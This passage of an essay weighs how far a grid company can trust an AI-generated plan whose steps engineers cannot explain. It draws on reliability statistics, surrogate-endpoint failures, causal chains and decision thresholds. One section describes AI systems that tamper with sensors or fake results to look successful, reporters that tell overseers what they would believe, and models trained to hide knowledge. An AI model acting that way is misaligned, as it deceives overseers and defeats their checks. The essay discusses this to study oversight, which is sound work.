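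Critics reply that science today has far more researchers, who search for alternatives more systematically than scientists did in the 19th century. This may also be true of electrical engineering, where the basic theory is well established. But the company's problem is not mainly about theory, because engineers who understand electricity perfectly could still fail to imagine how 40 changes in timing might interact with equipment that the plan never mentions.

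A common response is to reserve some probability for "something else." The engineers can estimate how much by checking how often similar projects ran into trouble from a cause nobody had listed, even though they do not know what the "something else" is. If this happened in 2 of 40 earlier projects, 5% would be a reasonable starting point. The figure should probably be higher for a plan with steps that nobody understands, since the earlier projects presumably had no such steps.

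The engineers should reserve probability for an unforeseen failure once, for the plan as a whole. If they added a 2% chance of "something else" to each of the 40 steps and treated these chances as independent, they would end up with a 55% chance of an unforeseen failure, perhaps without noticing. jefftk made a similar mistake in the first version of his cryonics estimate, which included so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

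Barrett and colleagues list such possibilities under "unknown unknowns" in a checklist of doubts about AI safety cases. They suggest acknowledging the limits of the evidence and planning how to watch for surprises. For the grid, this might mean recording the behavior of every relay during a trial, including those that nobody expects to be affected.

### A statement of confidence for the grid plan

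Suppose the company has measured its engineers' error rates with planted faults and looked up what went wrong in earlier projects. Its engineers could then write to the directors:

> These figures are chances that the plan will work as designed, assuming it needs all 40 steps. They are not chances of avoiding a blackout, because a step that fails may do no harm. Engineers have checked 30 steps. There is about a 74% chance that all 30 will work, and at least a 70% chance however the possible failures are related. We have medium confidence in this estimate because it draws on tests of how often we miss faults, but those tests covered only familiar faults. Another 6 steps have worked in simulation. The chance that all 6 will work on the real grid is between 70% and 95%, probably in the upper part of that range, because they depend on the same simulator and would tend to fail together. We have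 low confidence in this estimate because nobody has compared the simulator with a real grid that uses these settings. The 36 steps together have about a 54% chance of all working, or between 40% and 95% if we assume nothing about how failures are related. We cannot explain the remaining 4 steps and have no reliable estimate for them. If failures are independent, the whole plan has about a 3% chance of working if each of these 4 steps has a 50% chance, and about a 44% chance if each has a 95% chance. We do not know whether the other 36 steps would reduce blackouts without these 4. None of these figures includes the roughly 5% chance of failure from a cause we have not thought of. We have not yet estimated the risk of a region-wide collapse. When we do, we will include the chance that our own argument is wrong.

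The engineers can update each part separately. If they compare the simulator with records of real faults, they can revise the paragraph on the 6 simulated steps. If they work out what an unexplained delay does, they can move that step to the paragraph on checked steps and recalculate the total.

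## What does a record of past success show?

The engineers had no reliable estimate for the 4 steps that nobody can explain. They might get one by checking how often the AI system's earlier plans worked or by running more trials of this plan. Computational reliabilism allows this, because under it people can accept a result when they have good reason to think the process behind it is reliable. But it has no standard for how long a record must be or how closely the past cases must resemble the new one.

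### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that after half a century of using lithium to stabilize mood, they were still unsure why it worked. London was arguing against the view that hospitals should avoid AI systems that cannot explain their diagnoses, even when those systems are more accurate than the alternatives.

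London argues that an explanation is only as good as the theory behind it, and that medical theories are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because theory predicted that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because more of these people were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group. London concludes that where people understand causes this poorly, testing whether something works matters more than explaining it.

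He would still limit each AI system to the tasks on which people have tested it, and he applies this limit to the pneumonia rule about asthma. The rule correctly predicted which patients would die under the usual care, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been a mistake because nobody had tested it for that decision. Other philosophers reply that patients' health also depends on what doctors do with a prediction, so a less accurate system that doctors can interpret may sometimes help patients more. A trial that measures patients' health can settle which system does better in a particular hospital.

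London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people know the causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. Running a grid is closer to building bridges than to prescribing lithium, so the directors can reasonably ask for an explanation first and turn to results for the steps that the engineers can't explain.

### Two strong records

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this practice or AI-supported screening. The AI program marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

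The researchers counted the *interval cancers* with each method, meaning cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cases against 93. With so few cases, the 12% difference could easily be due to chance, and the true rate with AI could be anywhere from a third lower to almost a fifth higher than without it. The trial still met its preset standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Radiologists using AI also found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, with no more false alarms.

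This is strong evidence even for someone who doesn't know how the program recognizes a tumor. The researchers counted actual cancers, assigned women to the groups at random, and studied the same population that Sweden would go on screening. But the evidence covers only the arrangement they tested. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the program as Transpara version 1.7.0, and radiologists read every scan alongside it. A hospital that let a newer version read scans alone could not rely on this trial.

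Google DeepMind's hurricane model has a strong record of another kind. It contains no physics and relies on patterns in historical records, James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025). In the 2025 Atlantic season, it predicted storm tracks better than the center's official forecast at nearly every range, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). By early September 2026, it was ahead again in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, by up to 30% for five-day forecasts, the same station reported in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

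Forecasters record each prediction of a storm's position in advance, so nobody can adjust it afterward, and later measure how far off it was. They also compare the model's errors with those of a "no-skill" forecast, which is based only on how storms usually behave and how the current one is already moving. A model that did well only because the season's storms were easy to predict would not beat that baseline by much.

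However, adopting the grid plan would change the grid, whereas forecasting a hurricane does not change its course. An AI system could predict every blackout under the present settings and still be wrong about what new settings would do. The mammography trial is therefore the better example for the company to follow, because the researchers changed how clinics worked and then measured the results.

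### What 300 successes show

Suppose operators have carried out 300 of the AI system's plans without a failure, and that each plan had the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The probability of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p were 1%, this would be about 5%, so a failure rate above 1% would make such a record surprising. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After n successes and no failures, the bound is about 3/n, so 3,000 successes would lower it to about 0.1%.

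The bound does not give the chance that the next plan will work. That also depends on what people believed before the trials. One conventional starting point is a *uniform prior*, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next m trials also succeed is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If an AI system's first 300 plans have all succeeded, and we considered every success rate equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next plan succeeds is 301/302, or 99.7%. The probability that the next 300 all succeed is 301/601, or about one half. We cannot reliably tell from this record whether the system never fails or fails on average once in 500 plans, since a system with that failure rate would complete 300 plans without a failure more than half the time.

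The 99.7% covers only one trial, and even a company with a single plan would need the new settings to work every time a line fails or demand surges, for as long as it used them. If each such event counts as one trial, a grid that has come through 300 of them has only an even chance of coming through the next 300 without a failure.

### Failures too rare to test for

A record of past success is hard to rely on when a failure would be catastrophic, because the acceptable failure rate is so low. Aviation rules, for example, set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for an airliner's critical systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that a program that has run without failure for some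 time has an even chance of running that long again without failure, if nothing else is known about it. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, people would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Even when testers run many copies of a system at once, a rare failure can take too long to appear. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait over a million years to see a failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

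Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often first. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, increasing the amount of testing by a factor of nearly 12 increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than 4. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

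Engineers often try to avoid the problem by adding a backup. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that a shared flaw might make them fail together once in 10 million hours, and a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal the flaw. The testers would conclude that the pair was 1,000 times safer than it was. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

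Systems that act rarely and are quick to test are an exception. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing would take about 16 months. Grid protection may qualify, since serious faults are uncommon and a computer can simulate them quickly. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that easy simulated testing makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test is trustworthy. The company could simulate 10 million faults and still not know whether the simulator models a sticking relay correctly.

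Littlewood and Strigini add that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on what other evidence people can collect, so they never claimed a fixed limit. Where people cannot collect enough evidence, one remedy is to design the surroundings so that no single program has to be so reliable. For example, the company could keep a separate device that disconnects an overloaded line regardless of the plan's settings.

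### What people believed before the test

Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, so much depends on how confident people were before testing. A uniform prior is convenient, but it treats a failure rate of 90% as just as likely as one of 1%, which few engineers believe. They may also be unable to justify any other complete set of prior probabilities.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the grid engineers state only what they can justify, then calculate the least favorable conclusion consistent with it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for the lowest possible chance that a program will get through its next m uses without failing. Suppose the engineers can justify only 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Before any testing, the chance of 300 successes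 in a row could be as low as 87%. After 300 successes, the chance of another 300 is at least 94%. If they can justify only 50% confidence, the minimum after the same test is 80%.

In the first of these cases, the worst possibility is that the remaining 10% probability falls on a failure rate of about 1 in 400. Such a system has a good chance of passing 300 trials and then failing at least once in the next 300. Engineers who cannot justify any belief about the failure rate get no guarantee, just as no number of simulations could narrow a probability range of 0 to 1.

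These calculations assume that the trials are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that this assumption can make estimates extremely optimistic, because a program with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. For example, 300 trials in one mild summer could all succeed even if the plan fails in every ice storm.

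Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), reports that a perfect record can sometimes give less confidence than one with a few failures. An unbroken run of successes can be a sign that the tests were all alike, while scattered failures suggest that they covered varied conditions. Salako and Zhao also found that if people start with too little confidence in a system, favorable tests will eventually lower their confidence. The company should therefore decide how varied its trials must be before deciding how many to run.

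### From many tasks to one plan

Another problem with using a system's record on other tasks is deciding which of those tasks to count. Suppose 190 of the AI system's 200 earlier grid plans worked (95%). Only 20 of the 200 were for grids with as much wind power as this one, and 15 of those worked (75%). Two of the 20 also contained steps that nobody could explain, and both worked. The company could accurately quote a success rate of 95%, 75% or 100%, depending on which plans it counted.

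Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Here that is probably the 20 windy grids, since two cases are too few. But someone still has to decide that wind power matters more than, say, the age of the relays. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two software projects are, and asked whether a program that lands an aircraft resembles one that controls it in flight. An engineer who knows the purpose of an unexplained delay can judge which earlier grids are comparable, but the company wanted to use the record because no engineer knows the purpose.

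An AI model can succeed at one task and fail at a very similar one. In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best AI models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right on repeated tries and across all the variants, they averaged 85.8%. They could solve every group at least some of the time, so they had the ability but applied it inconsistently.

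These figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary questions, because the researchers started from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong. Most of the wrong answers also involved reading pictures, which may matter little for a grid plan. But the drop shows why average accuracy on single answers is a poor guide to work that must be right every time. A system that chooses a good delay for one relay may choose a bad one for a nearly identical relay.

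Conditions also change between the earlier plans and the new one. The developer may have updated the AI system in the meantime, as developers of medical software do. A good record on one measure also may not extend to another. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the center's official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go in 2025 were better than the average for the previous five years, but its forecasts of their strength suffered because so many storms intensified rapidly.

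Rare disasters are especially likely to be missing from a record. If an ice storm that would make the plan fail comes once in 20 years on average, a one-year trial has about a 95% chance of missing it. A system can also have an excellent record before it fails badly. US telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. If 200 grids each use the system's plans for a year, they provide 200 years of experience if their weather is unrelated, but far less if they all have the same mild winter.

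Other harms take time to appear. The Swedish researchers finished enrolling women in December 2022 but could not publish the rate of interval cancers until January 2026, because they had to wait for those cancers to develop. On the grid, a longer relay delay might let a transformer run slightly too hot during each fault and shorten its life by years. A trial of a few months would record fewer blackouts and no damage. The company could measure the transformer's temperature as a surrogate, but it would need evidence that temperature predicts lifespan.

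### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that to establish a cause in medicine, people normally need evidence both that it is correlated with the effect and that some mechanism connects the two. Under this *Russo-Williamson thesis*, results alone are normally not enough, because a correlation may have another explanation, as when asthmatic patients died less often because they received better care. Evidence of a mechanism is not enough either, because the mechanism may be too weak to matter or another may cancel it out.

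The main objection is that medicine has established many causal claims without evidence of a mechanism. Critics, including the philosopher Jeremy Howick, point to treatments that doctors rightly accepted long before anyone knew how they worked. Assigning patients to groups at random already rules out most other explanations of a difference, so a large, well-run trial may be enough on its own. Demanding a mechanism can also do harm. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a maternity clinic in Vienna disinfect their hands, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because it did not fit their theories of disease.

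Defenders reply that the thesis requires evidence *that* a mechanism exists, but not knowledge of its details. A good enough trial can provide that evidence, because some mechanism must have produced a large difference between randomly chosen groups. This answers the aspirin example, but it makes the thesis much less demanding. If a trial can provide both types of evidence, the company does not need a separate explanation of the 4 steps to conclude that they prevent blackouts where it tested them.

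Knowing the mechanism matters more when people want to apply a result somewhere new. Suppose the company chooses 20 of its districts at random, uses the four steps in ten of them, and finds far fewer blackouts in those ten over several years. It would have good reason to think the steps work when individual districts like these use them, but it would not know whether they work when every district uses them at once. Current that one district turns away may flow into the next, and in the trial some neighboring districts still had the old settings. An engineer who knew what each delay did to the current could work out whether this was a danger. Without that knowledge, the company would have to test larger and larger groups of neighboring districts.

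## Can every stage succeed and the plan still fail?

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and many expected these drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether they did.

The researchers first gave each patient one of three drugs, encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and recorded the patient's heartbeat. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could continue, according to a US government summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had qualified, and the researchers had randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The treatment's first stage had therefore succeeded in every patient whose survival the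 trial compared. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs after an average of 10 months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The researchers stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide. They kept testing moricizine, but later stopped that early too because more patients were dying on the drug than on the placebo. In the final analysis of the first two drugs, summarized in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent, caused most of the extra deaths, and the researchers could not explain why.

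The extra heartbeats were a surrogate, something people measure because it is quicker or easier than measuring the outcome that matters. The grid company may be tempted to use one too, because severe blackouts are rare, while engineers can measure every day how well the voltage holds steady after a disturbance. If the plan improves voltage stability, the directors may conclude that it will also prevent blackouts.

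### When a better surrogate means a worse outcome

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) coined the term *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the standard statistical criteria.

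Suppose the company scores the reliability of each of its 100 districts in points. The plan raises voltage stability by one unit in 60 districts, where a unit is worth 1 point. It lowers stability by one unit in the other 40, where a unit is worth 10 points, perhaps because those districts have little backup power.

| | 60 districts | 40 districts | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in stability (units) | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |
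| Value of one unit (points) | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Change in reliability (points) | +1 | −10 | −3.4 |

An analyst who knew only the first two averages would multiply 0.2 by 4.6 and predict a gain of 0.92 points per district, but the plan actually causes a loss of 3.4 points per district. Both averages are correct, but the prediction is wrong because the plan lowers stability in the places where stability matters most.

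The company could rule this out by measuring, in each district, how much the plan changes stability and how much each unit of stability affects reliability. If it cannot measure the second, it could still be sure that no district would end up worse off if it knew that the plan doesn't lower stability anywhere, that more stability never makes a district less reliable, and that the plan does no harm in any other way.

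*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a less demanding set of conditions, which allows some individual losses:

- Cases with a higher surrogate tend to have better outcomes, both with and without the treatment.
- Whatever level of the surrogate one picks, at least as many cases are above it with the treatment as without.
- Among cases with the same surrogate value, treated ones do at least as well as untreated ones.

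If all 100 districts start with the same stability, the plan fails the second condition, because 40 of them end up below that level. The company could see this from a list of districts, even if it didn't know what stability was worth in each.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging a surrogate. Could the treatment worsen the outcome without going through the surrogate? Could the surrogate and the outcome be related only because something else affects both? Could the treatment change the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome in another?

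The grid example fails on the third question. The heart trial probably failed on the first, since drugs that only suppressed a harmless symptom would not have killed anyone. It may also have failed on the second, if the extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death. In that case the trial would not strictly be a surrogate paradox as Chen and colleagues define it, but doctors who relied on the surrogate would have made the same mistake.

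Even a good trial cannot fully answer the third question. Each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, so nobody can observe how both would have affected the same patient. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by considering a range of possible patterns of individual effects, all consistent with the data. The method relies on the surrogate only as far as the worst of these possibilities allows. If the data cannot rule out that the surrogate and the outcome move in opposite directions, the method gives the surrogate almost no weight. This caution also means that it makes less use of a surrogate that is actually good.

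Another method, in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025), estimates the probability that the paradox will occur in a new study. Unlike the heart researchers, the company can also switch a district between the old and new settings in alternate weeks to see how each affects its stability, although blackouts are too rare to compare this way.

### Causes that do not chain

The averages in the grid example mislead because they combine unlike districts. But reasoning from one stage to the next can also fail in a single case. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, discusses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it and ducks. It passes over his head, and he survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused him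 to survive, and it did not make his survival more likely.

The boulder threatens to kill the hiker, but it also prompts him to duck, which removes the threat. Someone who considered only the second effect would wrongly conclude that falling boulders help hikers survive.

The philosopher David Lewis, who held that causes always chain, replied that the boulder did cause the hiker to survive. He thought people deny this because they confuse what happened in this case with what boulders generally do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes the debate as hard to settle. Even if Lewis is right about this hiker, falling boulders are generally dangerous. The company needs to know what its new settings will generally do, so it can leave the debate open.

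An engineer who checks the plan link by link could make the mistake the example warns against. Suppose step 12 lets a line carry too much current, and the overload triggers an emergency device that disconnects some customers to keep the line from failing. The engineer could confirm that step 12 triggers the device and that the device protects the line, then wrongly conclude that step 12 protects the line. Without step 12, there would have been no overload.

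### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Even a trial that measures the right outcome shows only what happened where people ran it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2011) asks how anyone can get from "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us." One good experiment on an electron can establish the charge of every electron, but many causal connections are less dependable because they rely on a complex interaction of factors that may be missing elsewhere.

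*Causal inference and random trials* (2013) sets out the argument that Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie think people need in order to apply a result in a new place:

- The policy worked there.
- The same causal principle operates here.
- The *support factors* that the policy needs are present here, for at least some people.

A randomized trial can establish that a policy worked where it was tested. People who want to use the policy elsewhere need other evidence that it can work in the same way there and that its support factors will be present. Support factors are the other conditions a cause needs to produce its effect, as a match needs oxygen to burn.

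Cartwright and Hardie illustrate this with two nutrition programs. *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program* (Heaver, 2002) describes the first as one of very few in the world to have reduced malnutrition on a large scale over a long period. In the 1990s Bangladesh began a similar program, which gave food to undernourished pregnant women and young children and taught mothers about nutrition. According to REF (2013), the UK's assessment of university research, the British government's aid department became concerned that infants were not gaining more weight and paid for an evaluation. Evaluators eventually found that the program had done little for children's nutrition.

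Cartwright and Hardie point to a missing support factor. In Tamil Nadu, mothers usually decided what their children ate. In rural Bangladesh, husbands often did the shopping, and in many households the husband's mother controlled how the family shared its food, so the program had taught people who could not act on what they learned. Some families also replaced the child's normal meals with the extra food.

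Failures do not automatically carry over to new settings either. After the heart trial, doctors became wary of giving flecainide to people with other kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that their caution often went beyond the evidence, because the trial included only people who had had a heart attack. If the plan failed in one of the company's districts, engineers would similarly need to know why before ruling it out in the others.

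### When expansion removes the support

Sometimes a support factor is present at first, but expanding the program uses it up. In 1996 California began reducing class sizes across the state, partly because a randomized trial in Tennessee had found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. The Tennessee schools had enough qualified teachers for the trial. California's schools suddenly needed thousands more, and many of the teachers they hired had little experience or training, which reduced the benefit of smaller classes.

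On the grid, the support factor might be spare capacity in neighboring districts. Suppose that when a line fails in the trial district, the new settings maintain power by sending an extra 30 megawatts through a line that the district shares with others. The shared line can carry another 100 megawatts, so the trial succeeds. After the whole region adopts the plan, a storm damages lines in four districts at once. Together, the four districts send an extra 120 megawatts through the shared line, which disconnects automatically to prevent damage. Its current moves to other lines and overloads them in turn, until much of the region has no power.

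The trial could run for ten years without any sign of this danger. The company could test the plan in all 100 districts, one at a time, and succeed in every one. These tests would improve the statistical bound on how often the plan fails when one district uses it, but the company still wouldn't know what happens when four districts need the same line.

Yet the engineers could foresee the cascade from the trial if they measured the extra 30 megawatts on the shared line and calculated that four districts sending that much at once would overload it. They could do this even if nobody could explain the purpose of the delay. A one-district trial should therefore measure what the district sends to its neighbors, as well as whether its own customers keep their power. This helps only with effects that somebody thinks to measure, and only if the engineers ask how those effects add up.

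### When success is only apparent

In the examples so far, people could at least trust their measurements. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI system whose actions might make the measurements misleading.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, and a camera shows people what is inside. For each possible sequence of actions, part of the system predicts what the camera will show. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted pictures people would rate most highly. Suppose that sequence is too complicated for anyone to follow, and afterward the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal. The system may have stopped a thief, but it may also have replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera.

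Rewarding the system for good-looking pictures does not solve this problem, because a real diamond and a convincing picture of one earn the same reward. The search may even favor the fake, since controlling a picture can be easier than controlling everything else in the vault, as a commenter on *ARC's first technical report* points out. More cameras would make fakery harder, but a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible, but they also consider it dangerous for people to need more and more of them to protect the diamond from their own security system.

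*Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes looking for a solution inside the AI system. To predict correctly what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the system must take the tampering into account, so that information is somewhere in its calculations even though the picture does not reveal it. Training the system to report such information truthfully is the problem that gives the paper its title. As Cotra noted in the comments, people would not have to understand how a thief took the diamond, as long as they could understand the answer that it was gone. Likewise, the grid company would not need to understand the 4 unexplained steps if it could get a truthful answer to whether any line will overload.

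A *reporter* is an added part of the system that answers questions. The obvious way to train one is on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer, but this could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* uses the system's calculations to report whether the diamond is there. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the same answers in every case that people judge correctly, so the training cannot distinguish them. They disagree only when people would be fooled, which is when a truthful answer matters most. If the people who prepared the training data made mistakes, the human simulator would even score better, because it would make the same mistakes.

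In 2021 the three authors hoped that a year's work would bring significant progress. Researchers have since shown that models often contain information that their answers leave out:

- *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its written answers were wrong.
- Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They then tested ways to help an investigator guess the fact. The most effective were to write the beginning of the model's response and let the model continue from there.
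- *MechELK* (2026) reports finding such hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another approach, which is to train a model under evaluators of varying quality and tell it how good each one is. The hope is that people can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would reward, even though no such evaluator took part in the training.

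Researchers can measure success in experiments like that of Cywiński and colleagues because they know the hidden fact. In the vault example, nobody knows whether the diamond is real, and a method that works when people can check the answer might still behave like a human simulator when they cannot. The problem Christiano and colleagues posed therefore remains open. The company could still use these methods to look for warning signs. If one revealed that the AI system had predicted an overload it did not mention, the engineers would have a strong reason to stop. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence that the plan was safe.

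The grid's data could also falsely show success without anyone intending it. One of the 4 unexplained steps might change how often the meters report, so that they miss outages shorter than a minute. The company's screens would then show fewer outages while customers had just as many. The company could check for this by comparing its figures with records that the plan does not affect, such as customer complaints and the start times of hospitals' emergency generators.

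### When success at each stage is good evidence

People often reason from one stage to the next, usually without trouble. In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern observes that people find it hard to think of cases where causes fail to chain, even when told that such cases exist. He takes this as a sign that everyday causes usually do chain, and he proves that they must under certain conditions. The main condition is that the first event can affect the last only through the middle one.

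In Halpern's example, a student's top grade gets her into Cornell University, so she moves to Ithaca. Her grade can affect where she lives only by affecting which university accepts her. With a slightly lower grade, she would have gone to a university in another city, so the grade caused her move to Ithaca. The boulder does not meet the condition because it affects the hiker's chances directly, by threatening to hit him, as well as by making him duck.

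Some steps of the grid plan may meet this condition. Suppose one step charges a battery in the early afternoon so that it is full by evening and can prevent a shortage when demand peaks. If the new schedule affects the evening only through the amount of charge in the battery, the company can test each link separately. It can confirm that the schedule fills a battery that would otherwise have been partly empty, and that the extra charge prevents shortages. Together these results are good evidence that the schedule prevents shortages. The engineers would also have to check that afternoon charging does not overload a line, since the schedule could cause harm that way too.

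Halpern's result applies to one case at a time, so the company should confirm both links in each district rather than on average. In the example of the surrogate paradox, the averages would still suggest the wrong direction of effect even if the plan affected each district's reliability only through that district's voltage stability.

The relay delays are much less likely to meet Halpern's condition. A delay that protects one line can also send current onto others, so it can affect blackouts through those lines too. Unless the engineers can find and measure these other routes, they can infer little from success at each stage about whether the relay steps prevent blackouts across the region.

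## When is it justified to act without understanding the whole plan?

People can be justified in carrying out a plan that will probably not work. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two medical examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat a patient for it even when they think the patient probably has something else. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be almost certain of the diagnosis first. The grid company likewise has to judge how likely the plan is to work and whether that is likely enough, given how much good or harm it could do.

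### How likely must success be?

Let p be the probability that a plan succeeds, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it fails, with both measured against what would happen if nobody acted. Acting then brings p × G − (1 − p) × L on average, and not acting brings zero. Acting is therefore better on average when

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose the full grid plan would prevent 10 blackouts if it worked and cause a collapse as bad as 90 blackouts if it failed. The company should act only if the probability of success is above 90 / (90 + 10), or 0.9. Doctors call this the threshold model, and *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer.

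The company can lower the threshold without learning anything new about the plan by starting with a few districts and restoring the old settings at the first sign of trouble. If this cuts the loss to 10, and the company can still get the full gain by expanding later, the threshold falls to 10 / 20, or 0.5. But the loss falls this far only if failures show up early. If half of them appeared only after the whole region had adopted the plan, and still caused a loss of 90, the average loss would be 50 and the threshold would be 50 / 60, or about 0.83.

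The formula also assumes that every failure does harm, but some of the 4 unexplained steps might do nothing. If a plan works with probability p, does harm with probability h and otherwise changes nothing, acting is better when p × G exceeds h × L. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, a plan with a 45% chance of working is worth carrying out only if its chance of doing harm is below 5%.

### What the formula leaves out

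The company may know the probability only as a range. Its engineers put the chance that the 36 checked and simulated steps all work at between 0.40 and 0.95, so they can't tell whether it meets a threshold of 0.5. A cautious company would act only if the lowest figure met the threshold. This rule makes sense when mistakes are hard to undo, but a company that always followed it would put up with frequent blackouts whenever it knew little about the remedy.

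The formula also treats one loss of 90 as equal to nine losses of 10. The company can change course after a loss of 10, but no later gain can make up for a loss that destroys it. Suppose an organization accepts 20 plans in a row, each with a 95% chance of success, and any failure would destroy it. Its chance of surviving all 20 is about 36%.

Finally, the company may be able to learn more before it decides. Suppose the probability of success is 0.92, just above the threshold of 0.9. Acting now is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = 2 on average. If a test that costs 1, including the cost of delay, would show for certain whether the plan works, testing first is worth 0.92 × 10 − 1 = 8.2. Testing is the best choice for probabilities between 0.1 and about 0.99. Below that range it is better to reject the plan without a test, and above it to act at once. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with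 probability of disease* describes the same three zones in medicine, where doctors rule out a disease, investigate further, or treat without more tests. Real tests make mistakes, which narrows the range where testing is best.

### Do higher stakes change what people know?

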